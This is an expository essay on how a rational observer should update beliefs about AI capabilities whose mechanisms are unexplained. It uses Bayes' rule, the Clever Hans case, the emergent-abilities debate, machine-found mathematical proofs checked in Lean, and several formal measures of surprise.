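# How Rational Agents Should Update on Capabilities They Cannot Explain

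## What is a capability that nobody can explain?

An unexplained capability is something a system can do reliably through a process the observer cannot explain. Such capabilities existed before computers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites the steam engine, which worked before thermodynamics could explain it, and the aeroplane, which inventors developed by trial and error before much of aerodynamic theory existed.

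Artificial intelligence (AI) has made unexplained capabilities routine. The developers of a modern AI system choose a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure that adjusts those numbers until the network does well on many examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text. The method such a network uses to add two numbers is somewhere in its parameters, but no person wrote it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that tries to reverse-engineer these networks, in almost all cases the developers do not understand the method either.

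An observer who encounters such an ability still has to form beliefs about it. She may want to know whether it is real, what else the system can do, and whether someone could use it to cause harm. Statistics, epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief) and decision theory are all relevant to how she should proceed, and most of the relevant theory is older than the AI systems that are now the main test cases.

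### Capabilities and mechanistic models

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of "capability" in AI research and set out three candidates. The first ties a capability to a stated domain, so a model can add whole numbers below a thousand, for example, if its answers match the correct sums over that range. The second is based on the model's internals, so a network can add if some part of it performs addition, even if that part is seldom active. The third comes from the study of human intelligence, where psychologists look for a few underlying factors that explain why some people score better than others across many tests. A network with a dormant adding circuit has the capability under the internal definition but may well lack it under the domain definition, because it never outputs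 the right sums. For an observer who sees only outputs, the domain definition is the workable one, and it defines a capability as reliable success on a kind of task over a stated range of cases.

A mechanistic model is an account of the parts and steps that produce a behaviour, detailed enough to predict when it will fail. For example, someone who knows that a pocket calculator has room for eight digits can tell which multiplications will exceed its capacity without trying them. Sharkey and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a person understands a neural network if she can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

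A plausible story about how a system works may not explain its ability well enough to predict where that ability fails. Anwar and colleagues report that the language model GPT-4 was much less accurate on one counting task when the correct answer was an improbable number such as 83 than when it was a probable one such as 100. A person who counts objects one by one has no special trouble with 83, so someone who assumed that GPT-4 counted the same way would not have predicted this drop in accuracy.

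### Three accounts that may be missing

People who say that nobody can explain a capability may mean that nobody predicted that it would appear, that nobody knows how the system performs the whole class of tasks, or that nobody can trace how it reached one particular output. An observer can have any one of these explanations without the others.

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model produced a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To find out, the researchers built a substitute network that approximates the original with units that are easier to interpret,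 and traced how those units influenced one another. Units associated with Dallas raised the activity of units associated with Texas, and these, together with units associated with capitals, favoured "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity in the original model with activity associated with California, the model produced "Sacramento". They concluded that the model uses the two-step route alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

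That is a good account of one answer, but it does not cover how the model handles geography in general, or for which cities the shortcut would determine the answer and make it wrong. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect, but cannot guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate in others.

Most explanations that cover a whole class of tasks are for small networks and simple problems. Sharkey and colleagues mention modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and take away twelve. A small network trained on such sums learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers had not predicted this method, but after the network learned it, they worked out a general account of the ability.

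### Prediction without explanation

The clearest evidence that forecasting a result is different from explaining it concerns the effect of a model's size. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes an odd combination of properties in large language models. One is that a model's loss, which measures its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers increase parameters, training data and computing power. The loss follows a simple curve (a power law) over several orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate a much larger model's loss in advance.

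Specific abilities, by contrast, improved abruptly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Someone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted that the largest model could hardly add. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad test of language understanding, where guessing alone would score 25 per cent. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, while the version with 280 billion reached 60 per cent.

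Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a language model's abilities to predicting the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might be asked to continue, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. Average performance can therefore be predictable even when performance on a single task is not. The researchers are open about not knowing which abilities will jump, or when. They add that an ability can stay unknown after training until somebody happens to type the input that brings it out. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

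Researchers can use the smooth loss curve to make predictions without being able to explain it. Simon and colleagues group such scaling laws with Kepler's and Ohm's laws as simple regularities that are found by experiment and that theory should eventually derive from something deeper. Kepler could predict the position of Mars long before Newton explained its motion. An observer who can forecast accurately from a curve should therefore be modest about how much she understands. She also shouldn't assume, after working out how a mechanism operates, that she could have predicted it.

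New capabilities were still hard to forecast four years later. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report as finding that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

### How much researchers understand of current models

Researchers understand only a small part of how models work. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. The methods that give the finest detail can need more computing power than is practical for the largest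 models. Most of them also explain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a plan that a model carries out over several pages is much harder to analyse.

Findings about one network may not hold for similar networks either. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that when researchers identify a circuit (a group of components that together perform some function) in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, they typically do not know whether it exists in the next size up or in a copy trained from a different random starting point.

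Developers can record every parameter and every intermediate value in a network, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain, so lack of access isn't what prevents them from explaining a capability. Simon and colleagues argue that the data, the network and the training rule can all be inspected, but their interaction is too complex to describe simply. They expect a scientific theory of learning to emerge, but it would mainly describe coarse statistics of training. An observer who wants to know how a particular model solves a particular kind of problem would still need other tools.

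### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence before an observation is a prior, and the credence after taking the observation into account is a posterior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to what the observer saw. For two competing hypotheses, A and B, the rule has a convenient form in terms of odds:

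posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B)

Suppose an evaluator gives a system a problem of a kind she doubts it can solve. Her credence is 0.1 that the system has a general method for such problems and 0.9 that it lacks the ability. A system with the method would solve the problem with probability 0.9, since even a good method sometimes fails. A system without it would succeed with probability 0.05, through a lucky guess or a half-remembered answer.

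The system solves the problem. The prior odds were 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so the posterior odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. Her credence in the general method rises from 0.1 to 0.67. She sets a second problem of the same kind, and the system solves that too. Multiplying by 18 again gives odds of 36 to 1 and a credence of 0.97.

This calculation uses no information about how the system works. Updating requires likelihoods, which an observer can sometimes estimate without knowing the mechanism. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even when its action in the body is poorly understood, because the trial measures how often patients recover with and without the drug. The evaluator has no such control group. To measure how often systems without a general method solve problems of this kind, she would first have to know which systems lack the method, which is what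 she is trying to find out. Her figure of 0.05 for this rate is therefore a judgement. The table varies that figure and keeps her prior and her 0.9 fixed.

| Chance of success without the general method | Credence after one success | Credence after two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Reasonable evaluators could defend any of these rows. If the problem has millions of possible answers and the system can only guess, 0.005 is too high. If some shortcut gives the right answer to half of such problems, 0.5 is correct, and two successes should leave her doubtful.

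The second update also assumes that, for a system without the general method, success on one problem makes success on the next no more likely. This is true of lucky guesses but often not of shortcuts. Suppose any shortcut that solves the first problem is certain to solve the second. The second success is then slightly more probable without the general method (1) than with it (0.9), so it should lower her credence from 0.67 to 0.64. To know which assumption fits, she would need to know something about how the system works internally. She may not be able to learn this from its outputs, since, as Barez and colleagues note, two models with identical behaviour may perform radically different computations, one robust and the other brittle.

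An error in the prior does less lasting damage than an error in the likelihoods. If the observer had started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, three successes would have brought her to 0.98, so a tenfold error in the prior takes about one extra test to correct. An error in the likelihoods enters again with every observation, and more testing of the same sort does not remove it. The central difficulty with unexplained capabilities is that, without a mechanism, she has little basis for choosing the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires. Both of her hypotheses may also be false, in which case her model is misspecified and further updating will only divide her credence between two wrong answers.

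### Conservation of expected evidence

Whatever likelihoods she chooses, her credences have to fit together over time. The rule known as conservation of expected evidence requires that the credence she expects to have after an observation, averaged over the possible results, equals the credence she has now. For a hypothesis H and a test that the system may pass or fail:

P(H) = P(pass) × P(H given a pass) + P(fail) × P(H given a failure)

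Before the first problem, the evaluator's probability of a success is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.135. A success would raise her credence in the capability from 0.1 to 0.67, a large shift that statisticians measure as Bayesian surprise. A failure, with probability 0.865, would lower it to about 0.012. Weighting each result by its probability gives 0.09 + 0.01, which is the 0.1 she began with, so the unlikely large rise and the likely small fall cancel out.

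An observer who counts a success as evidence for the general method must therefore count a failure as evidence against it, though perhaps only weak evidence. She also cannot expect new evidence to raise her credence on average. If she is sure that next year's models will leave her more impressed with AI, she already has grounds to be more impressed and should raise her credence now.

The rule applies to expected credences, so actual credences can still rise several times in a row. Several small revisions in the same direction can even be the most likely outcome. For example, the evaluator gives a probability of about 0.7 to five failures in a row, each of which would lower her credence a little. But the rule limits the chance of a large total rise. If her credence starts at 0.1, she must give it at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever reaching 0.9, because a greater chance would put her expected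 credence above 0.1. An observer whose credences have climbed from low to high for one AI ability after another should suspect that she began too low or that her likelihoods were wrong throughout.

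## Has the capability really been shown?

The evaluator in the worked example assumed that the system had solved her problem. In practice, an observer usually starts from a score, a demonstration or an announcement, any of which can look impressive even if the system lacks the ability. The observer should therefore begin updating by asking exactly what happened and how likely it was to happen without the ability, before asking how the system works or what else it can do.

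At least five explanations can fit an impressive result, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | How it produces the result | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Real ability | The system has a general method for problems of this kind | Success continues under all the checks below |
| Leaking cue | The questioner or the setting gives the answer away | Ask questions to which nobody present knows the answer |
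| Memorised answers | The system has met these problems, or close copies, before | Use problems that are newer than its training data |
| Misleading metric | The scoring rule makes a gradual difference look dramatic | Score the same outputs by another rule |
| Selective reporting | Someone publishes the successes and leaves out the failures | Count every attempt |

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed able to do arithmetic. A questioner, often his owner, Mr von Osten, set a problem, and Hans tapped out the answer with his foot. He also seemed to read, spell, name the weekday of a given date and recognise musical notes. Believers and sceptics argued over him until a scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to run experiments (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013).

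Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, Hans got 29 of 31 right. He read numerals correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8 per cent of 49 trials when he did not. These figures all but rule out real arithmetic. A horse that could add correctly nine times in ten would have less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of getting three or fewer of 31 sums right.

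Pfungst still had to find out what Hans was responding to. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. Pfungst then noticed that after setting a problem, questioners leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, their heads jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. By making these movements on purpose, Pfungst could get whatever answer he liked. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

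So Hans did have a remarkable ability, but it was reading his questioners' tiny movements. People who watched Pfungst work with the horse without knowing what to look for never saw these movements. The questioners did not know they were making them, so even an honest questioner could cue the horse.

Earlier observers had tried to exclude visual cues and had failed. Von Osten's blinders were small and stuck out from the horse's head, and in 39 of 108 trials with them Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials, which von Osten counted as trials in which Hans could not see. With them included, Hans was right about half the time when his view was supposedly blocked, far more often than chance would allow, and several observers concluded that he did not need to see anyone. A faulty control can be worse than no control because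 people stop looking for the artefact.

### How an artefact limits what a result can show

The evaluator can quantify this problem by adding a third hypothesis to her earlier two. Her credence that the system has a general method is still 0.1. She now gives 0.05 to the test problems and their answers having leaked into its training data, and 0.85 to its having neither the method nor the answers. The system solves a problem with probability 0.9 if it has the method and 0.05 if it has neither. If the answers leaked, the probability is also 0.9 rather than 1, because the system may recall some of them wrongly.

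One success raises her credence in the general method from 0.1 to 0.51, and a second raises it to 0.66. After that it hardly moves. Lucky guessing is already almost out of the running, and the two hypotheses that remain predict further successes equally well, so their odds stay at the 2 to 1 with which they began. However many problems of this sort the system solves, her credence cannot rise above two thirds. When an artefact predicts the results as well as the ability does, the limit is

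highest possible credence = prior for the ability ÷ (prior for the ability + prior for the artefact)

The limit is lower for more surprising abilities. If her prior for the general method had been 0.01, with the same 0.05 for a leak, no number of successes could raise her probability for the method above 0.17. An observer can therefore accept that a system scored 100 per cent on a very hard test and still reasonably doubt that it has the ability, if she can name an artefact that was more probable beforehand.

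To get past the limit, she needs a test for which the hypotheses predict different results. Pfungst ran such a test when he kept the answer from the questioner. If, after many successes, she writes a new problem whose answer cannot have leaked, a system that relied on leaked answers would solve it with probability 0.05. If the system solves it, her odds against the leak rise from 2 to 1 to 36 to 1, and her credence in the general method rises to 0.97. If it fails, her credence drops to 0.17. The result on one new problem is stronger evidence than the results on a thousand old ones, provided that the problem really is new. If a near copy was already on the internet, she has repeated von Osten's mistake with the blinders, because a leak could still explain the success.

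### The dispute over emergent abilities

The scoring rule can mislead an observer even when nobody has leaked anything. AI researchers have argued about this since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described jumps like the one in GPT-3's addition as emergent. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of their examples was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the model's design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later beat chance.

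*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Slides on the paper by the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) identify the underlying quantity as the probability that each token is correct. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets a mark only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the model earns the mark in about 0.1 per cent of attempts. This rises to about 3 per cent at a probability of 0.7, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a graph of marks that is flat and then rises steeply. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers looked at the digits that models got right in addition problems, the models improved gradually with size.

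Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that scoring only exact matches could hide steady progress, and on six tasks they found that small models' loss was already improving while their accuracy was still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and because they could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

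Later work has supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, rather than by whether they answered correctly. Scores still began to rise only after a model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the field and conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. They would rather settle the matter by looking inside the network for a compact mechanism that explains the ability, but they note that nobody has yet done this for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and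 colleagues catalogued. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

The dispute is mainly about whether the abilities appear suddenly. The reply doesn't show that GPT-3's correct sums are an illusion: the largest version can add three-digit numbers and the small ones can't. The right metric depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone who plans to rely on the sums needs the exact-match score, because a total with one wrong digit is useless to her. The smoother metric is the right one for forecasting the next model, because it may show progress before any sums come out right.

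A deeper objection concerns what the ability is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a model could score well on a test without having the general skill that the test's name suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends trusting a claim of emergence more if it still holds when the metric, the prompt and the subset of problems are changed, and if researchers can also find a mechanism.

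### Outputs that anyone can check

For some results, the observer can check the output herself, so she doesn't have to trust the test. The best examples come from mathematics in 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, one can undo the map in a small region around any point, and the conjecture held that one could then undo it everywhere. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map of three variables that has such a determinant but that one cannot undo everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that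 the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output, so nobody who sees only the output can recover the input. The third number in the output, for example, is

2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃

This is 0 for the input (0, 0, −1/4). For (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0, and for (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it is 0 again. The other two numbers in the output also agree. A patient student could check all this, including the determinant, without knowing anything about Claude Fable. Ramos and colleagues independently checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs.

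Finding the map was much harder. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao counted 1,299 equations that must hold for the determinant to be constant, whereas a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He judged brute force highly unlikely to find such a map.

Most proofs are too long to check by hand in this way, but mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes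 Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work on a task and exchange messages) took 88 hours to find a case where this happens, in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it.

Few mathematicians doubt the proof, but they have learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans". It does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, or show how the idea might be useful elsewhere.

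When a computer checks the proof, people only have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm because no proof of a false statement would pass the check, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

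The same issue affects the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Around 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code did not state the paper's main theorem for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The computer check therefore does not cover the conjecture itself, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. OpenAI later retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. An observer should be nearly certain of a theorem once somebody has compiled the code and checked that it states the theorem, and somewhat less certain if the paper only comes with code.

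### Certain output, unknown process

A checked proof settles whether the theorem is true but doesn't show how the system found it. Mathematicians have since explained much of the Jacobian counterexample geometrically, although Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients. Even a complete geometric account would explain why the map works, not how Claude Fable came to propose it.

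The record of the work may be of little help. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. Reading it all at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take more than 700 years. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning for its October release, which is described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

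An observer can still rule out some processes. If a problem was open, the system cannot have memorised a published solution, and Tao's count makes blind search a poor explanation of the Jacobian result. But cues are harder to rule out. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. OpenAI's staff also steered the agents by asking separate groups to look for a proof and a disproof, moving agents over from other problems, and passing useful ideas between groups.

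OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, told NPR that he believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it disclosed. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The theorem is true whoever is right, but the answer matters to anyone who wants to know what the agents could do on a problem where nobody already had a promising strategy.

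Verifying the proofs also doesn't rule out selective reporting. OpenAI disclosed that for some problems in First Proof, an earlier trial of AI on research mathematics, it had presented the best of a few attempts. When the company announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not reported how many others it had tried at similar cost without success. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that there had been failures on other major problems. These failures matter because a capability is *reliable* success over some range of problems. Ten proofs would be equally good mathematics whether they came from twelve attempts or a thousand, but the success rate would be 83 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. An observer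 who hears only of successes, and updates on each one as if it were a random trial, will end up too confident. For the October results, OpenAI also published figures on how many problems it had attempted, so an observer can take the failure rate into account.

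## How surprising is it, and how is surprise measured?

An observer who accepts that a success is genuine still has to judge how far it departs from what she expected. Researchers have proposed many measures of surprise, which can differ on how surprising the same result is. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of them. Of the two best known, one measures how improbable a result was and the other how much it changed the observer's beliefs.

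### Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise

Shannon surprise comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened:

Shannon surprise = −log₂ P(result)

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives surprise in bits, and each extra bit means the event was half as probable. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and three heads in a row carry 3. The evaluator in the worked example gave the system's first success a probability of 0.135, so the success carried 2.9 bits, while a failure would have carried 0.2.

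Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between her posterior and her prior. It adds up one term for each hypothesis H:

Bayesian surprise = sum of P(H given result) × log₂(P(H given result) ÷ P(H))

The first success raised her credence that the system had the general method from 1/10 to 2/3 and lowered her credence that it lacked the method from 9/10 to 1/3. These changes contribute 1.82 and −0.48 bits, so the Bayesian surprise was about 1.35 bits. The second success produced a Bayesian surprise of only 0.43 bits, because by then she thought it more likely than not that the system had the method.

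Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed this measure and tested it on eight people who watched clips of television and video games. A program used simple features such as colour and motion to estimate how surprising each part of the picture was. People directed 72 per cent of their eye movements to places more surprising than average, and surprise predicted their gaze better than the five other measures in the test. The formula is older, and *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) traces it to work in 1995 on artificial curiosity, in which a learning program was rewarded for observations that changed its beliefs.

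KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, which gives 1.02 bits for the same success, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Shannon surprise can be very high when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the evaluator asks the system for 20 random digits, and all her hypotheses make every string equally likely. Any string it prints had a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, so its Shannon surprise is about 66 bits. But the string doesn't change her credences, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. She would not be surprised in the everyday sense either. *What Makes Something Surprising?*, a philosophy paper, uses its own abstract as an example. Readers had no reason to expect it to have exactly 190 words, but they don't find that surprising.

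A simple equation links the two measures:

Bayesian surprise = Shannon surprise − average of −log₂ P(result given H), weighted by the posterior

The system's first success would have carried 0.15 bits of surprise if the evaluator had been sure that it had the general method, and 4.32 bits if she had been sure that it lacked it. Weighted by her new credences, these average 1.54 bits, which is the surprise that her hypotheses do not explain. Subtracting this from 2.89 gives 1.35 bits. For the random digits, her hypotheses explain none of the 66 bits. This is harmless because the digits are noise, but unexplained surprise would matter a great deal if her hypotheses were wrong.

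### Four questions about a new capability

Modirshanechi and colleagues sort the definitions of surprise into four families according to what they measure. Someone who has just seen a system do something new can use each family to answer a different question.

| Family | Question about the capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How unlikely did the observer think this result was? | Shannon surprise |
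| Change-point detection | Has the system changed since she last tested it? | Bayes factor surprise |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | How badly does the result clash with a belief she was committed to? | Confidence-corrected surprise |
| Information gain | How much has she learned? | Bayesian surprise |

Prediction surprise includes ordinary forecasting errors. If the evaluator expected a score of 30 and the system scored 60, she was wrong by 30 points. When her forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, squared error and Shannon surprise rank results in the same order.

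Change-point measures suit systems that their developers can update between tests. Suppose a system fails five problems and then solves one, and the evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer replaced it after the fifth. Bayes factor surprise divides the probability of the result under her original beliefs by its probability under her current ones. After five failures she is nearly certain that the old system lacks the method, so the probability of a success has fallen from 0.135 under her original beliefs to 0.05, and the ratio is 2.7. That raises her credence in a replacement from 5 to 12 per cent. If the system solves the next problem too, her credence rises to 64 per cent, and she should discount most of what she learned from the five failures.

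Confidence-corrected surprise depends on how committed the observer was to a belief. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, illustrate this with colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One strongly expects the first candidate to get the job, and another has no idea who will. Both give the second candidate a probability of 0.25. If the second candidate gets the job, Shannon surprise is the same for both colleagues, but confidence-corrected surprise is higher for the one who expected the first candidate.

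Faraji and colleagues measure surprise as the divergence between the observer's current belief and the belief that a naive observer, who started with equal credence in every hypothesis, would form from the new result alone. After the system's first success, a naive evaluator would give the general method a credence of 0.95. The real evaluator had given it 0.1, so the divergence is 3.4 bits. It would be 1.2 bits if the real evaluator had started at 0.5.

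Information gain covers Bayesian surprise, which measures the change in the observer's beliefs about her hypotheses, and a variant, postdictive surprise, which measures the change in her predictions. After the first success, the evaluator's probability for another success rises from 0.135 to 0.62. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) point out in *Novelty or Surprise?* that Bayesian surprise is a result of learning, not its cause, because the observer can calculate it only after she has updated. A low value may mean that there was nothing to learn, or that there was something to learn and she failed to learn it.

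### When Bayesian surprise is low but should not be

An observer who is almost certain of a wrong model learns very slowly. Suppose an evaluator's credence in the general method is one in a million instead of 0.1. The first success raises it to 18 in a million, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.00005 bits. If lucky guesses are independent, she gives three successes in a row a probability of about 1 in 8,000, yet after seeing them her credence in the method is still below 1 per cent. It passes one half only at the fifth success, and it would never have risen if it had started at exactly zero.

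This caution would be reasonable if she had good grounds for such a low prior, but the measure is the same whether she did or was merely overconfident. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that Bayesian surprise becomes "stubborn" as data accumulate. Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. Physicists had measured so many other lifetimes that a standard update on this one would barely have changed their beliefs about how long such particles last.

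Confidence-corrected surprise handles this case better. It is 4.2 bits for the evaluator who started at one in a million, because a naive observer would have reached a very different conclusion. But the naive observer gives each hypothesis equal credence, so the measure depends on how the evaluator divides the hypotheses. Splitting "lacks the method" into "guessed" and "had seen the answer", for example, changes the naive starting point and therefore the surprise.

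Bayesian surprise fails more seriously when every hypothesis gives the observation the same low probability. Suppose the system says that the problem contains a misprint, works out what the author must have meant, and solves the corrected problem. The evaluator had given this response a probability of 1 in 10,000 whether or not the system had the general method. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her credences do not change and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

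Itti and Baldi discuss a case of this form and argue that it favors their measure, because an outlier detector would draw attention to data that don't help the observer choose between her hypotheses. They are right if one of the hypotheses is true, but if neither is, the result is her best evidence that she needs another one. The table compares this case with the others.

| What the evaluator sees | Shannon surprise (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Confidence-corrected surprise (bits) |
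|---|---|---|---|
| A success, with a prior of 0.1 for the method | 2.9 | 1.35 | 3.4 |
| A success, with a prior of one in a million | 4.3 | 0.00005 | 4.2 |
| The corrected misprint, with a prior of 0.1 | 13.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Twenty random digits, with a prior of 0.1 | 66.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

None of the three measures picks out the misprint. Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise give it the same value as the random digits, and Shannon surprise gives it a much lower one. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to compare the Shannon surprise she got with what she expected. She expected about 66 bits from the digits and got 66. She expected an average of about 0.6 bits from an ordinary test problem, but the misprint gave her 13.3. Statisticians use comparisons of this kind, called predictive checks, to find out whether a model is wrong.

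Wang and colleagues describe a similar correction, residual information surprise, which subtracts the surprise of the most probable result from that of the actual result. It is zero for the random digits, since no string was more probable than any other. They object that calculating it properly would require an oracle who knew the true probabilities. An observer can use her own probabilities instead, but then a large residual shows only that she thought the result much less likely than some other.

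### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues' own measure of surprise uses mutual information, which is how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. The measure does not rely on hypotheses about the mechanism. The observer estimates mutual information from her first *n* observations, adds *m* new ones and estimates it again. Mutual information surprise is the difference between the two estimates.

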